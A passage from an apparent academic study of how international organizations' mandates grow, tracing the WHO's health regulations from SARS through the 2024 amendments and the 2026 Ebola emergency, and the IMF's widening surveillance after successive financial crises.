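- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

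A state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to two of the questions. A cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia would meet the first two, so a government in China's position could no longer wait for proof that the disease had crossed a border. The same test now applies to most diseases, including cholera, plague and yellow fever, the only ones the old rules covered.

The power to declare an emergency was the most novel. The director-general must consult the affected state and hear an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision and can declare an emergency over the state's objections. After declaring one, the director-general must recommend how governments should respond.

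Kamradt-Scott (2015) argues in *Managing Global Health Security* that members, worried by how independently the WHO had acted during SARS, also used the revision to add legal and procedural controls. Fidler traces several of these through the drafts. The first full draft, of January 2004, contained no criteria for issuing recommendations. Under the final text, the director-general must weigh the scientific evidence and choose measures that restrict traffic no more than necessary, and an affected state may put its case to the Emergency Committee. The early draft also seemed to oblige states to admit WHO investigators. Members insisted on consent, though the WHO may tell other states about a refusal if it thinks that refusing help makes the disease more likely to spread.

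The new regulations became binding in 2007 on every member that had not opted out, and none rejected them as a whole. This opt-out procedure was a much faster way to reach every state than the IAEA's additional protocol. The text then served for nearly two decades, until the amendments of June 2024. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call these amendments the most significant reform since the text was adopted.

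### What SARS added to a revision already under way

By 2002, before SARS was identified, the secretariat had proposed that the revised International Health Regulations include a wide scope, the use of unofficial sources, recommendations in emergencies and minimum national capacities to detect disease. The epidemic therefore supplied few of the ideas, but it plainly sped up the revision. Eight years of work had produced one failed draft, and the Assembly adopted a finished text two years after SARS. A review of the book *Disease Diplomacy* in E-International Relations describes SARS as the outside shock that helped the secretariat win governments over. Bird flu outbreaks in Asia in 2004 added to the pressure.

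It is harder to establish whether SARS also changed what governments were willing to accept. One piece of evidence is a forecast Fidler published in March 2003, in *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control*. He expected poorer countries to oppose any legal duty to improve their disease surveillance unless richer ones paid for it, and thought that members would probably settle for letting the WHO make recommendations on the subject. In 2005 they accepted a binding duty without any firm promise of money. SARS is the most obvious reason they went further than a well-informed observer had expected.

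Before the epidemic, according to the same article, the WHO secretariat had proposed that states be obliged to apply the measures it recommended in an emergency. Under the 2005 text, however, the recommendations are only advice. A state may take stricter measures if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive alternative would protect its people equally well. Governments had just seen the WHO use its advice against Toronto and Hong Kong, which probably did not make them more willing to be bound by it.

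### Hammarskjöld at Suez

Dag Hammarskjöld, UN secretary-general from 1953 to 1961, is the best-known earlier example of an executive head improvising in a crisis. In the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly took it up. On 4 November, at the suggestion of Canada's foreign minister, Lester Pearson, the Assembly gave Hammarskjöld 48 hours to produce a plan for an international force to secure a ceasefire.

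The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping forces, so Hammarskjöld worked out the principles himself. Among them were that the great powers would supply no troops and that the force would not try to dictate the outcome of the conflict. The General Assembly approved the principles on 7 November and left him to issue whatever instructions the force needed. He settled the terms of its entry with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and the first soldiers arrived within about a week. Later peacekeeping operations followed much of this pattern.

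Brundtland had no vote behind her travel warnings during SARS, although nobody doubted that epidemics were the WHO's business. Hammarskjöld, who is sometimes remembered as having acted alone, had a vote behind him at each of the main steps, but the UN's power to act at all was in doubt. The Soviet Union maintained that only the Security Council could create a force and refused to pay for it. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the costs were legitimate expenses of the organization.

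### Swine flu and the emergency trap

On 25 April 2009 Margaret Chan, the second director-general after Brundtland, declared the first public health emergency of international concern, over a new H1N1 influenza virus that had caused deaths in Mexico. Unlike Brundtland during SARS, she was using a power that the WHO's members had granted.

The dispute was mostly about Chan's next decision, which was to declare a pandemic on 11 June. She used a scale of pandemic phases that came from the WHO's own guidance, not from the regulations. Until early May, the WHO's website described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but staff removed that criterion without public discussion. Twenty-two European governments had contracts to buy vaccine if a pandemic occurred, and Chan's declaration directly activated eleven of them. The disease turned out to be fairly mild, and much of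 the vaccine went unused.

Chan had kept the names of her Emergency Committee's members secret, except for the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. When the WHO published the names in August 2010, many of the members turned out to have close ties to drug companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had already condemned the lack of transparency. A WHO review committee later found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, but it criticized the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest.

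This was only a limited rollback. The World Health Assembly endorsed the committee's findings and asked the director-general to report on carrying out its recommendations, and the WHO revised its influenza guidance in 2013. Members curbed how the director-general used her discretion, but she kept the power to declare an emergency under the unchanged 2005 wording.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen see swine flu as an example of the "emergency trap". An organization gains emergency powers in one crisis, and its members make them permanent. Its officials then find it easier to treat the next problem as an emergency, because they no longer have to justify creating the procedure. They also have more reason to do so, since people will blame them if they don't use their powers, and using them increases their influence. Each emergency therefore makes another more likely. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen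 think international organizations are especially prone to this because parliaments, courts and the press watch them less closely than they watch governments.

One reply is that the member states chose this arrangement. They negotiated the regulations for more than a year after the first full draft, rejected the parts they disliked, and could have opted out. Kamradt-Scott adds that the duty to consult the affected state and the Emergency Committee is a significant check on the director-general. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen consider it very weak, because the director-general chooses the committee from a roster and need not follow its advice. They suggest having one body, perhaps made up of member states, declare the emergency and another decide on the measures.

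The members' consent rebuts the charge that the WHO usurped its powers, but not the argument about the trap, which concerns how officials behave once they hold a power legitimately. There is little evidence for the trap, though. In April 2009, Chan had to decide whether to declare an emergency when nobody knew how dangerous the virus was and young adults seemed to be dying at an unusual rate. A director-general who cared nothing for influence might well have declared one too. Testing the argument would require knowing whether officials declare emergencies more readily than the facts at the time warrant, and a single declaration can't show that.

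### When members accepted it afterwards

It helped Brundtland that SARS was contained with fewer than 1,000 deaths. In 1970 a predecessor had also disclosed an outbreak that a government was hiding, in Guinea, but it caused no comparable alarm and members did not turn his action into a rule. By 2003 other governments had suffered from China's silence, the Assembly had already endorsed the use of unofficial reports, and the staff had proposals ready.

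It also mattered that the travel warnings hurt only a handful of places, which could get them lifted by controlling the disease, while most members gained protection. In 1956, a large majority of the General Assembly, including the United States, likewise supported a force in Egypt. After swine flu, many rich governments had to pay for vaccine they didn't need, and their politicians were much less forgiving.

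Governments also kept a formal right to refuse in both cases. States could ignore Brundtland's advice in 2003, and Hammarskjöld's troops entered Egypt in 1956 with its consent. An executive head who claimed, without authority, to bind members would be asking them to approve far more.

None of these cases involved a sustained clash with the most powerful states. Isasi and Nguyen quote the lawyer Laurence Helfer, who expected the WHO to keep gaining authority as long as its interests matched those of states. He thought the real test would come when WHO officials asserted authority against the wishes of powerful countries. China in 2003 was only a partial test, since by April it needed the WHO's help to convince travellers that it was safe to return.

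## New duties without matching means: the WHO after Ebola and COVID-19

In 2009 critics accused Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, of declaring a pandemic too readily. She was then too slow to declare an international emergency over the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began in 2013, and did so only in August 2014. This counts somewhat against the idea of an emergency trap, because a director-general recently blamed for a false alarm may well hesitate to raise another.

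The United Nations then set up its own emergency mission instead of leaving the response to the WHO. This fits Kreuder-Sonnen and Hofmann's argument that in an intense crisis the organization expected to lead loses some of its role to others.

Several expert panels reviewed what had gone wrong and, according to Phelan and Gostin, stressed that governments had not complied with the 2005 health regulations. The committee that examined the regulations also put compliance ahead of changes to the text. Members did not amend the text again until 2022.

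In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic, the WHO created its Health Emergencies Programme, with a contingency fund to pay for the first steps of a response before donors answer an appeal. The standing programme and ready money gave the WHO a capacity to act that its legal power to declare emergencies could not provide. This capacity is easy to lose, because the fund has to be refilled after each use and donors lose interest between epidemics.

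After COVID-19 members rewrote the law, but the organization also lost one of its main funders.

### What the WHO could not do in 2020

The WHO first heard of the outbreak in Wuhan from journalists, scientists and health workers, not from an official Chinese report. When China confirmed the outbreak, it described a "SARS-like" virus, which wrongly suggested that the disease spread poorly between people. The WHO could ask for more information but could not make a government answer, and its investigators could enter a country only with that country's consent. It also had to keep much of what governments told it confidential unless it declared an emergency or met other conditions.

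Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, using the formal warning that members had created in 2005. Many governments did little until he called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Newspapers reported this as a formal declaration, although the regulations gave him no power to declare a pandemic. Phelan and Gostin think the delay in using the word was one reason governments were slow to act.

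Governments that reported promptly also had reason to regret it. South Africa identified the Omicron variant and reported it on 24 November 2021, and other countries responded with travel bans. Fear of such restrictions had already weakened the International Health Regulations before 2005.

An independent panel that the World Health Assembly had requested in May 2020 concluded that the International Health Regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". A separate review committee recommended more resources for the WHO and a way to monitor whether states met their obligations.

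### The amendments of 2024

Sixteen parties to the regulations, some on behalf of whole regions, proposed more than 300 amendments. Negotiations began in November 2022 and nearly collapsed. The Assembly adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session.

The best-known change is a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which applies only to communicable diseases. The event must meet, or be at risk of meeting, four conditions: it spreads widely to and within several countries, exceeds what health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid, coordinated action across governments and societies. Whenever the director-general declares an ordinary emergency, he must now also assess whether it is a pandemic emergency.

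Phelan and Gostin go through the new text article by article. Set against the problems of 2020, it looks like this:

| Problem during COVID-19 | What the amended text provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| No power to declare a pandemic | The director-general can declare a pandemic emergency | The regulations attach no separate powers to it |
| Late, incomplete reports | States must assess clusters of severe, unexplained respiratory disease | The old test probably covered these already |
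| A government that refuses to collaborate | The WHO "should" inform other states if the risk justifies it, where before it "may" have done so | The government can still refuse |
| Unequal access to vaccines and tests | In an emergency the WHO must assess needs and work to remove barriers to access | States help only as far as their laws and resources allow |
| Poor countries unable to pay for preparedness | A new mechanism reviews needs and helps states find money | No state has to pay a set amount |
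| Widespread breaches of the rules | A committee of states promotes implementation | It cannot punish, and its task is to assist rather than judge |

The amendments also require the director-general to tell all parties who sits on an Emergency Committee. The WHO had done this as a concession since the row over swine flu, but the rules had not required it.

The functional explanation of mandate growth, that governments delegate whenever acting alone leaves them worse off, fits this case poorly. COVID-19 did enormous damage, and the failures were well documented. If the explanation were right, governments would have given the WHO some right to demand information or to send investigators. Instead, they chose the non-binding "should" over "shall". Phelan and Gostin attribute this to worries about sovereignty, poor relations between the major powers and the parallel talks on a pandemic treaty.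 Timing may have mattered too. The 2005 regulations followed SARS by two years, whereas the 2024 amendments came more than four years after the first COVID-19 alert, when most governments had other priorities.

Members were more willing to broaden what the International Health Regulations cover. The regulations now include preparing for epidemics as well as responding to them, and they name equity and solidarity as principles. Developing countries had pressed for this because they saw the old text as a bargain in which they reported outbreaks and richer countries got the protection.

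### The states that opted out

Like the 2005 regulations, the 2024 amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States proposed shortening the deadlines for amendments in January 2022, and members agreed that May. The period for rejecting an amendment fell from 18 months to 10, and the wait before it took effect from 24 months to 12. Under the new timetable, states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the 2024 amendments, which entered into force for most states on 19 September.

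The United States sent its own rejection on 18 July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which summarizes a Reuters report. Its delegation had spoken in favour of the amendments thirteen months earlier, before the change of government. In a joint statement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy", as quoted in 9colonne's *who usa and italy refuse to sign amendments to international health regulations*.

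New Zealand rejected the 2024 amendments in March 2026, even though its former director-general of health, Ashley Bloomfield, had co-chaired the negotiations. It was one of four states with a later deadline, because it had rejected the change in timetable. *Baffling back-out*, an Otago Daily Times editorial opposing New Zealand's decision, counts five outright rejections, by the United States, Italy, Israel, Argentina and New Zealand. Seven more states said they had rejected the amendments because they needed more time. The earlier text still applies to the states that rejected the amendments but stayed in the WHO.

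The sovereignty objection describes the amendments poorly, because the WHO's recommendations remain advice. New Zealand itself adopted stricter measures against COVID-19 than the WHO advised. A better version of the objection is that important parts of the reforms were still undefined when governments had to decide. Barnett quotes a campaign group making this complaint in *New Zealand rejects WHO pandemic reform*, a newsletter hostile to the WHO. The complaint is partly true, because the amendments left the new committee to settle at its first meeting the terms of reference for itself and for the financing mechanism. But a state that later disliked the result could point to the clauses that make its contribution depend on its own laws and resources.

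By the newspaper's count, more than nine in ten of the 196 parties are bound. The United States exempted itself by opting out, but it could not stop the other parties from being bound, as a veto would have allowed.

### A treaty without its annex

Members put the terms that were harder to agree on into a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, points out that the treaty, unlike the amendments, binds only states that ratify it.

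No state can ratify the pandemic agreement yet. It can't open for signature without an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, the most contentious part, which members postponed. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

Rebel News, a Canadian outlet that opposes the treaty, reports in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) that Article 12 would have participating manufacturers give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of the relevant products in a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The director-general's declaration of such an emergency would trigger deliveries under binding contracts, so the new alert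 level would matter more than it does under the regulations alone. The treaty also states that nothing in it lets the WHO impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates.

The dispute is mostly about how to enforce the exchange. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody could then prove which company had used a sequence and owed something for it. Richer countries reasonably want scientists to be able to work on a new virus without first signing a contract, but a company with no contractual obligation has little reason to hand over a fifth of its output when its own government wants all of it.

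Even basic definitions were unsettled in September. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, described that month's talks as calm but without consensus. Delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", whether to exclude influenza viruses, and what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen.

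The annex was due in May 2026, but members extended the deadline by a year, according to a WHO statement reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). A ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished text. The negotiators reported significant progress and planned further rounds for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027. The agreement would still need ratifications after that, so for now it gives the WHO no new powers.

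### Money and the American withdrawal

The WHO is funded by assessed contributions, which are dues that every member owes, and by voluntary contributions from governments and other donors, who can specify how the money is used. An organization that relies on voluntary money may have a broad mandate but be able to do only what its donors want. In 2022 members decided to raise assessed contributions. A government can't withdraw its dues merely because it has lost interest in a project, so this was potentially the most important change in the WHO's means since the 2016 programme.

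However, a government can leave the WHO. President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw at the start of his second term, and the US government dates its exit to 22 January 2026. Barnett reports that Argentina followed in March.

The departure of a large contributor can cancel an increase in dues. If a member that pays a fifth of all dues leaves, the remaining members must pay 25 percent more to restore the old total. The departing member can also stop its voluntary contributions. The new financing mechanism can't fill such a gap by itself, because it is a means of seeking money and has no power to levy it.

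The United States has meanwhile pursued its own health agreements with 35 countries. They were due to take effect on 1 October 2026, but *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation* (Cullinan, 2026) reported the day before that they were not ready. Bilateral agreements can pay for clinics and laboratories, but they can't easily replace a system that collects outbreak reports from almost every country. HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) noted that the United States may itself lose some of that information.

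Leaving the WHO does not necessarily end a state's duties under the International Health Regulations. Phelan and Gostin treat the two as separate legal questions, and the regulations have had more parties than the WHO has had members. The United States may therefore still have to report outbreaks to the WHO under the older version of the regulations, even though it no longer helps fund the staff who read those reports.

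### Ebola again in 2026

The amended regulations soon applied to a large Ebola epidemic. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Laboratories in the Congolese province of Ituri had confirmed only eight cases, though officials suspected 246 more. He made the declaration before convening the Emergency Committee, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*. The WHO also said the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, an assessment the amended rules require.

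The alarm came much earlier than in 2014 but did not stop the epidemic. Uganda controlled its part of the outbreak quickly and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In the Congo, the disease kept spreading. By 17 November there had been more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

The WHO's finances were not the only cause of these problems. The outbreak involved the Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine or specific treatment existed when the outbreak began. In late November, WHO (2026) was still calling for better security and faster research. A richer WHO might have done more, but it could not have made eastern Congo safe for health workers. The epidemic also shows that an early declaration achieves little by itself. Members have spent two decades refining the rules for declaring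 emergencies, but declaring this one was probably the easiest part of the response.

### Whether the mandate has grown

The WHO's mandate has grown unevenly since 2020. It covers more subjects, and the director-general can make a new type of declaration. But the organization gained almost no power over governments, and a dozen states have rejected the amendments. The loss of American funding also counteracts the increase in dues.

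Phelan and Gostin nevertheless consider the reforms substantial. They are not neutral, since Gostin sat on a review committee and Phelan advised states during the process, but two of their arguments are strong. The new committee is the first mechanism for promoting compliance with the regulations. States rarely accept monitoring, and a weak committee gives later reformers something to strengthen. ICAO's compulsory audits also grew out of a weaker, voluntary scheme.

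They also argue that when members used the Assembly's power to make opt-out regulations for finance and access to medicines, they accepted a broad reading of that power. Members did so by consensus, which gives this reading a stronger basis than the contested resolution that failed to persuade the International Court of Justice in 1996. The next reform could use the same fast route instead of a treaty that takes years to ratify.

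South Centre adds that reaching any agreement was an achievement amid nationalist pressure and false claims about the WHO's powers. Broad support has also continued since the United States left the WHO. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness with three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*), although voting for a declaration commits a government to very little.

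The loss of American funding threatens some of the WHO's new duties more than others. Declaring a pandemic emergency and telling other states that a government has refused to collaborate cost almost nothing. The WHO must also share, within 30 days of a request, the files that manufacturers have submitted to it for product approval, which takes some staff time but not a large budget. It can probably still perform these duties without American money. Helping countries to build vaccine factories or train people to detect outbreaks is far more expensive. If other members don't replace the money, the WHO will be largely unable to carry out those duties, which poorer countries fought hardest to include.

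## Growth by reinterpreting the charter: IMF surveillance

The IMF still works from the text on surveillance that it adopted in the 1970s, while WHO members have revised their health regulations several times since 2005. Surveillance is the IMF's regular review of the economic and financial policies of all 191 members, including rich countries that never borrow. The IMF's Executive Board has widened surveillance through a series of decisions, mostly after a crisis revealed something the staff had missed.

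### What Article IV requires

The system of fixed exchange rates that the IMF oversaw broke down in the early 1970s. An amendment to its charter, the Articles of Agreement, took effect on 1 April 1978 and let members choose their own exchange arrangements. In return, a new Article IV barred them from manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage over other members or to prevent their external payments from adjusting. Members also took on a much softer duty to "endeavor" to direct their domestic policies toward orderly growth with reasonable price stability. The article requires the IMF to oversee the international monetary system and keep "firm surveillance" over exchange rate policies.

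Amending the charter again would require the approval of three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States has more than 15 percent, so it can block any amendment on its own. The Executive Board, whose directors represent single countries or groups of countries, can adopt most decisions by a simple majority of weighted votes, though it usually seeks consensus.

The IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012) sets the current rules for Article IV consultations, which should normally take place every year. IMF economists hold talks with the government and central bank and write a report. The Board then reaches its conclusions, normally within 65 days of the end of the talks. The economists always examine exchange rate, monetary, fiscal and financial sector policies. They examine other policies only if they significantly affect the stability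 of the country's economy or its external payments. IMF staff call such policies "macrocritical". Not every country has a consultation every year. The IMF completed 138 consultations and related reviews in the year to April 2026, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026).

### What the IMF added after Mexico and Asia

Until the mid-1990s, IMF staff paid little regular attention to banks. *The IMF and Its Mandate* (Towe 2024), a paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, attributes this partly to the charter, which defined the IMF's purpose in terms of the balance of payments. Staff had long believed that balance of payments problems came mainly from budgets, interest rates, trade and exchange rates.

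When Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994, investors discovered too late how little foreign currency its central bank had left. In 1996 the IMF created the Special Data Dissemination Standard, under which governments volunteer to publish important statistics on a fixed schedule. The IMF also issued its first guidance to staff on monitoring banking systems during consultations.

The Asian crisis began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread to countries whose banks and companies had borrowed heavily in foreign currency. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program. Its teams estimate how well a country's banks would withstand a severe shock and compare the country's financial regulation with international standards. Governments could decline an assessment, but by 2010 more than three quarters of members had volunteered for one, according to IMF (2010).

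The IMF did not need to amend its charter to make these additions, because governments could refuse to take part and the staff could present the work as a better way of doing an existing job.

### The amendment that the Asian crisis stopped

When the Asian crisis began, the IMF had the more ambitious aim of gaining authority over capital movements, meaning the loans, deposits and investments that cross borders. The Board could not grant this by reinterpreting the charter, because the charter expressly lets members control capital movements.

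On 21 September 1997, at a meeting in Hong Kong, the committee of ministers that guides the IMF said it was "time to add a new chapter to the Bretton Woods agreement" (IMF, *Liberalization of Capital Movements under an Amendment of the Articles*, 1997). The ministers told the Board to give high priority to drafting an amendment that would make free capital flows one of the IMF's purposes and give the organization what it called "appropriate jurisdiction" over them.

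Thailand's currency had already collapsed, but two days before the declaration Stanley Fischer (1997), the IMF's second-in-command, argued in *Asia and the IMF* that the turbulence was no reason to wait. He said the benefits of opening to foreign capital outweighed the costs, provided that countries prepared for it. Within months the crisis had reached Indonesia and South Korea. The money that had poured into the region was leaving, and a plan to make countries remove their controls had become much harder to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform*, a report for the US Congress, described the amendment as controversial and noted that there was no agreed text. The plan lapsed without a vote.

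Within two years, the Asian crisis had therefore helped the proposal to assess banks, which looked like a remedy for what had gone wrong, and ended the proposal to free capital movements, which was seen as part of the cause. The crisis also damaged the IMF's standing. The organization had encouraged countries to open up to foreign capital, and critics said the budget cuts and high interest rates it attached to its Asian loans had deepened the recession. Governments are unlikely to give more authority to an organization that they think made a crisis worse, even if its staff have a proposal ready.

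### A bankruptcy procedure for governments

When a company goes bankrupt, a court can bind all its creditors to a settlement that most of them accept. Governments have no such court. Bonds issued under New York law usually required every holder's consent to a change in payments, so a few creditors could reject a settlement and sue for the full amount.

In November 2001, with Argentina close to default, the IMF's first deputy managing director, Anne Krueger, proposed a Sovereign Debt Restructuring Mechanism. *Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, a paper published by the Group of 24 developing countries, explains that the mechanism would let a debtor in crisis and a qualified majority of its creditors agree on new terms that would bind all the creditors covered. The US Treasury quickly proposed instead that governments write majority-voting clauses into their new bonds.

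Krueger revised her plan in April 2002. That autumn Euromoney's *Market resists restructuring reform* reported that the leading industrial countries and the IMF's committee of ministers had endorsed it, over the objections of private lenders and of the borrowers it was meant to help. The borrowers feared that lenders would charge them more if default became easier. *Sovereign Debt Restructuring* disputes that any group of countries endorsed the plan and reports only that the ministers called for a concrete proposal. Its more cautious account fits better with what happened next.

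According to the IMF, by December 2002 the staff had narrowed the design so that an independent forum would verify claims and settle disputes, and the IMF's existing organs would gain no new legal powers. The plan still needed an amendment to the IMF's charter, because it would override creditors' contracts in national courts. In April 2003 the managing director, Horst Köhler, conceded that "there is not the required support". Cornwell (2003), in *US forces IMF to shelve debt default scheme*, attributed the strongest opposition to the US Treasury. Köhler also told the ministers that some directors still doubted whether a mechanism based on law was desirable at all (IMF, *Documents Related to the April 12, 2003 International Monetary and Financial Committee*, 2003).

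Argentina's default had exposed a gap in how governments restructure their debts, and the IMF had a detailed plan to fill it. The plan failed because the United States, which could veto it, preferred majority-voting clauses in bond contracts. These were already spreading, and Mexico had included them in bonds it issued in New York in February 2003. But the clauses don't help restructure bonds that lack them, and some holders of Argentina's old bonds fought the country in court until 2016.

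### A rule written before the crash

In 2007 the Executive Board replaced its thirty-year-old rules on surveillance. No crash prompted the change, but the United States and others had complained that the IMF was too lenient about undervalued currencies, particularly China's. The new decision also made financial sector policies a permanent subject of surveillance. This provision attracted less attention than the dispute over China, but it became part of the legal basis for compulsory assessments in 2010.

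The IMF failed to foresee the financial crash that began the same year. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and often praised the American and British approach to financial regulation. The evaluators blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Departments did not combine what they knew, and staff had little incentive to challenge the prevailing view.

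None of these faults came from a lack of legal authority. The IMF could discuss American banks at every consultation, and even with a full assessment, its economists might still have shared the general optimism. The one clear gap in its powers was that assessments were voluntary, and the United States and some other large economies had avoided them. Members could decide to make assessments mandatory, but they could not make the staff more sceptical by decision.

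### Compulsory assessments

In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to accept an assessment every five years. IMF staff had long wanted to make assessments compulsory. They raised the idea with the Board in March 2010, and the Board approved it by September.

According to Towe, the staff framed their case carefully, arguing that members already had to consult the IMF under Article IV and that the 2007 decision made financial policy part of every consultation. The IMF must treat its members uniformly, which seemed to rule out a duty for only some of them. The staff answered that the IMF could distinguish between members if its criteria were relevant to the charter's provisions. The managing director would therefore consult the Board and choose countries based on the size of their financial sectors and their links with other countries.

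The number of jurisdictions on the compulsory list has nearly doubled:

| Year | Jurisdictions | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | Every five years |
| 2013 | 29 | Every five years |
| 2021 | 47 | Every five years for 32, every ten for 15 |

The original 25 accounted for almost 90 percent of the global financial system, according to the IMF. The IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* explains that in 2013 the Fund adopted a new selection method that gave more weight to links between countries. Other members can still volunteer for assessment.

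This history fits the idea that a crisis creates an opening for an existing proposal. It also shows that the members kept control. The staff wanted assessments every three years, but some major shareholders insisted on the five-year interval they had promised in the G20.

The 2008 crash strengthened the IMF even though its surveillance had failed. Governments needed its loans, and in 2009 the G20 agreed to triple its lending resources. Critics could blame the IMF for missing the danger, but few thought it had caused the crash. The IMF's gain fits poorly with Kreuder-Sonnen and Hofmann's theory that the obvious organization loses authority in an intense crisis. However, the G20 also created the Financial Stability Board, a larger successor to an existing forum of regulators, and asked the two bodies to work together on warnings.

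### Spillovers and the decision of 2012

A policy that suits a large country's economy can still cause trouble in other countries. After 2008, for example, low American interest rates sent a surge of money into emerging markets. Under the 2007 rules, consultations focused on whether a member's policies kept that member stable, so the IMF had a weak basis for examining their effects on other countries.

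The Board's remedy was the 2012 Integrated Surveillance Decision, which also contains the consultation rules. It made the annual consultation a way to oversee the world economy as well as the individual member. The staff must now discuss the effects of a member's policies on other countries (spillovers) if these could significantly disturb the international monetary system.

At first, enough directors opposed the idea to delay it. The Board had planned to discuss it in early 2012 but had still not scheduled a meeting by the end of May, according to *IMF surveillance not yet integrated* (2012), a report by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. The Board adopted the decision on 18 July. It includes an assurance that "no new obligations are created for members", which probably made it easier to accept.

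The 2012 decision also gave the staff a framework for changing their advice on capital movements. Later that year the IMF set out the conditions under which it would recommend controls on them. It now had a formal policy on the subject, fifteen years after the failed amendment, but the policy was only advisory and was much more favorable to controls than the amendment.

### How far reinterpretation can go

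The 2012 decision draws a sharp line between what the IMF may examine and what a member must do:

| Subject | What the IMF may do | What the member must do |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | Examine it in every consultation and judge whether the member manipulates it | Avoid manipulation for either of the two forbidden purposes |
| Budgets, interest rates and financial regulation | Examine them in every consultation and recommend changes | Make its best efforts to promote stability |
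| Effects on other countries | Discuss them and suggest alternatives | Discuss them, without having to change its policies |
| Other policies, such as climate | Examine them if they significantly affect stability | Nothing beyond its existing duties |

Even the firmest of these duties is hard to enforce. To find that a member is manipulating its currency for an unfair advantage, the IMF must show that the member deliberately keeps the currency undervalued and does so to increase its net exports. The member gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt about its purpose.

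The compulsory assessments come closest to a new obligation, since a listed country can no longer decline one. But the country does not have to follow the advice. Under the charter, members also need not reveal the affairs of individual companies, so assessors may depend on national regulators for data on particular banks.

Reinterpretation has thus expanded the range of subjects the IMF covers far more than its power over members. The International Court of Justice's opinions on implied powers would suggest the opposite, since the Court was more willing to let an organization's powers grow than its subject matter. One reason the IMF's subject matter grew so much is that surveillance already covers anything that significantly affects economic stability, which includes a great many subjects. Another is that governments have less reason to fight a wider reading if they can ignore the resulting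 advice. The IMF can impose stricter terms on countries that borrow from it, but it does so through loan conditions rather than surveillance.

### Whether governments follow the advice

According to an IMF Board summary, apparently from its 2021 review, countries had implemented most recommendations from financial assessments, and politics was a common obstacle to the rest (IMF). That is encouraging, but countries usually find it easier to accept advice to improve a regulator's powers than advice to cut a budget deficit.

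Large countries that don't borrow from the IMF have the least reason to listen to its advice. In 2012 the Bretton Woods Project doubted that the new decision would give the IMF more influence over its biggest members (Bretton Woods Project 2012, *Revamped IMF surveillance*). In May 2026 Martin Mühleisen, a former head of the IMF's strategy department, thought the IMF had the right tools but needed to speak more forcefully (Mühleisen 2026, *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice*).

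It is also hard to tell whether wider surveillance has improved the IMF's advice. Towe found that the Board had expanded financial surveillance without setting measurable goals, and that country teams had no standard measure of the risk to a whole financial system. The IMF had also begun a three-year programme of cuts just before the crash, and for the following decade its budgets assumed no real growth. The Board often approved new work without new funds. Compulsory assessments of the largest financial sectors left less capacity for poor countries, so in 2017 the staff created a donor-financed fund to offer them a similar service. This filled part of the gap but gave the Board less control over a core activity.

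Meanwhile the staff took up subjects less obviously connected to exchange rates, including climate, gender and digital money. Towe attributes much of the later expansion to staff and management rather than to demands from members. This expansion supports Barnett and Finnemore's account of bureaucracies better than the compulsory assessments do, because the members' 2008 promise was decisive for those assessments.

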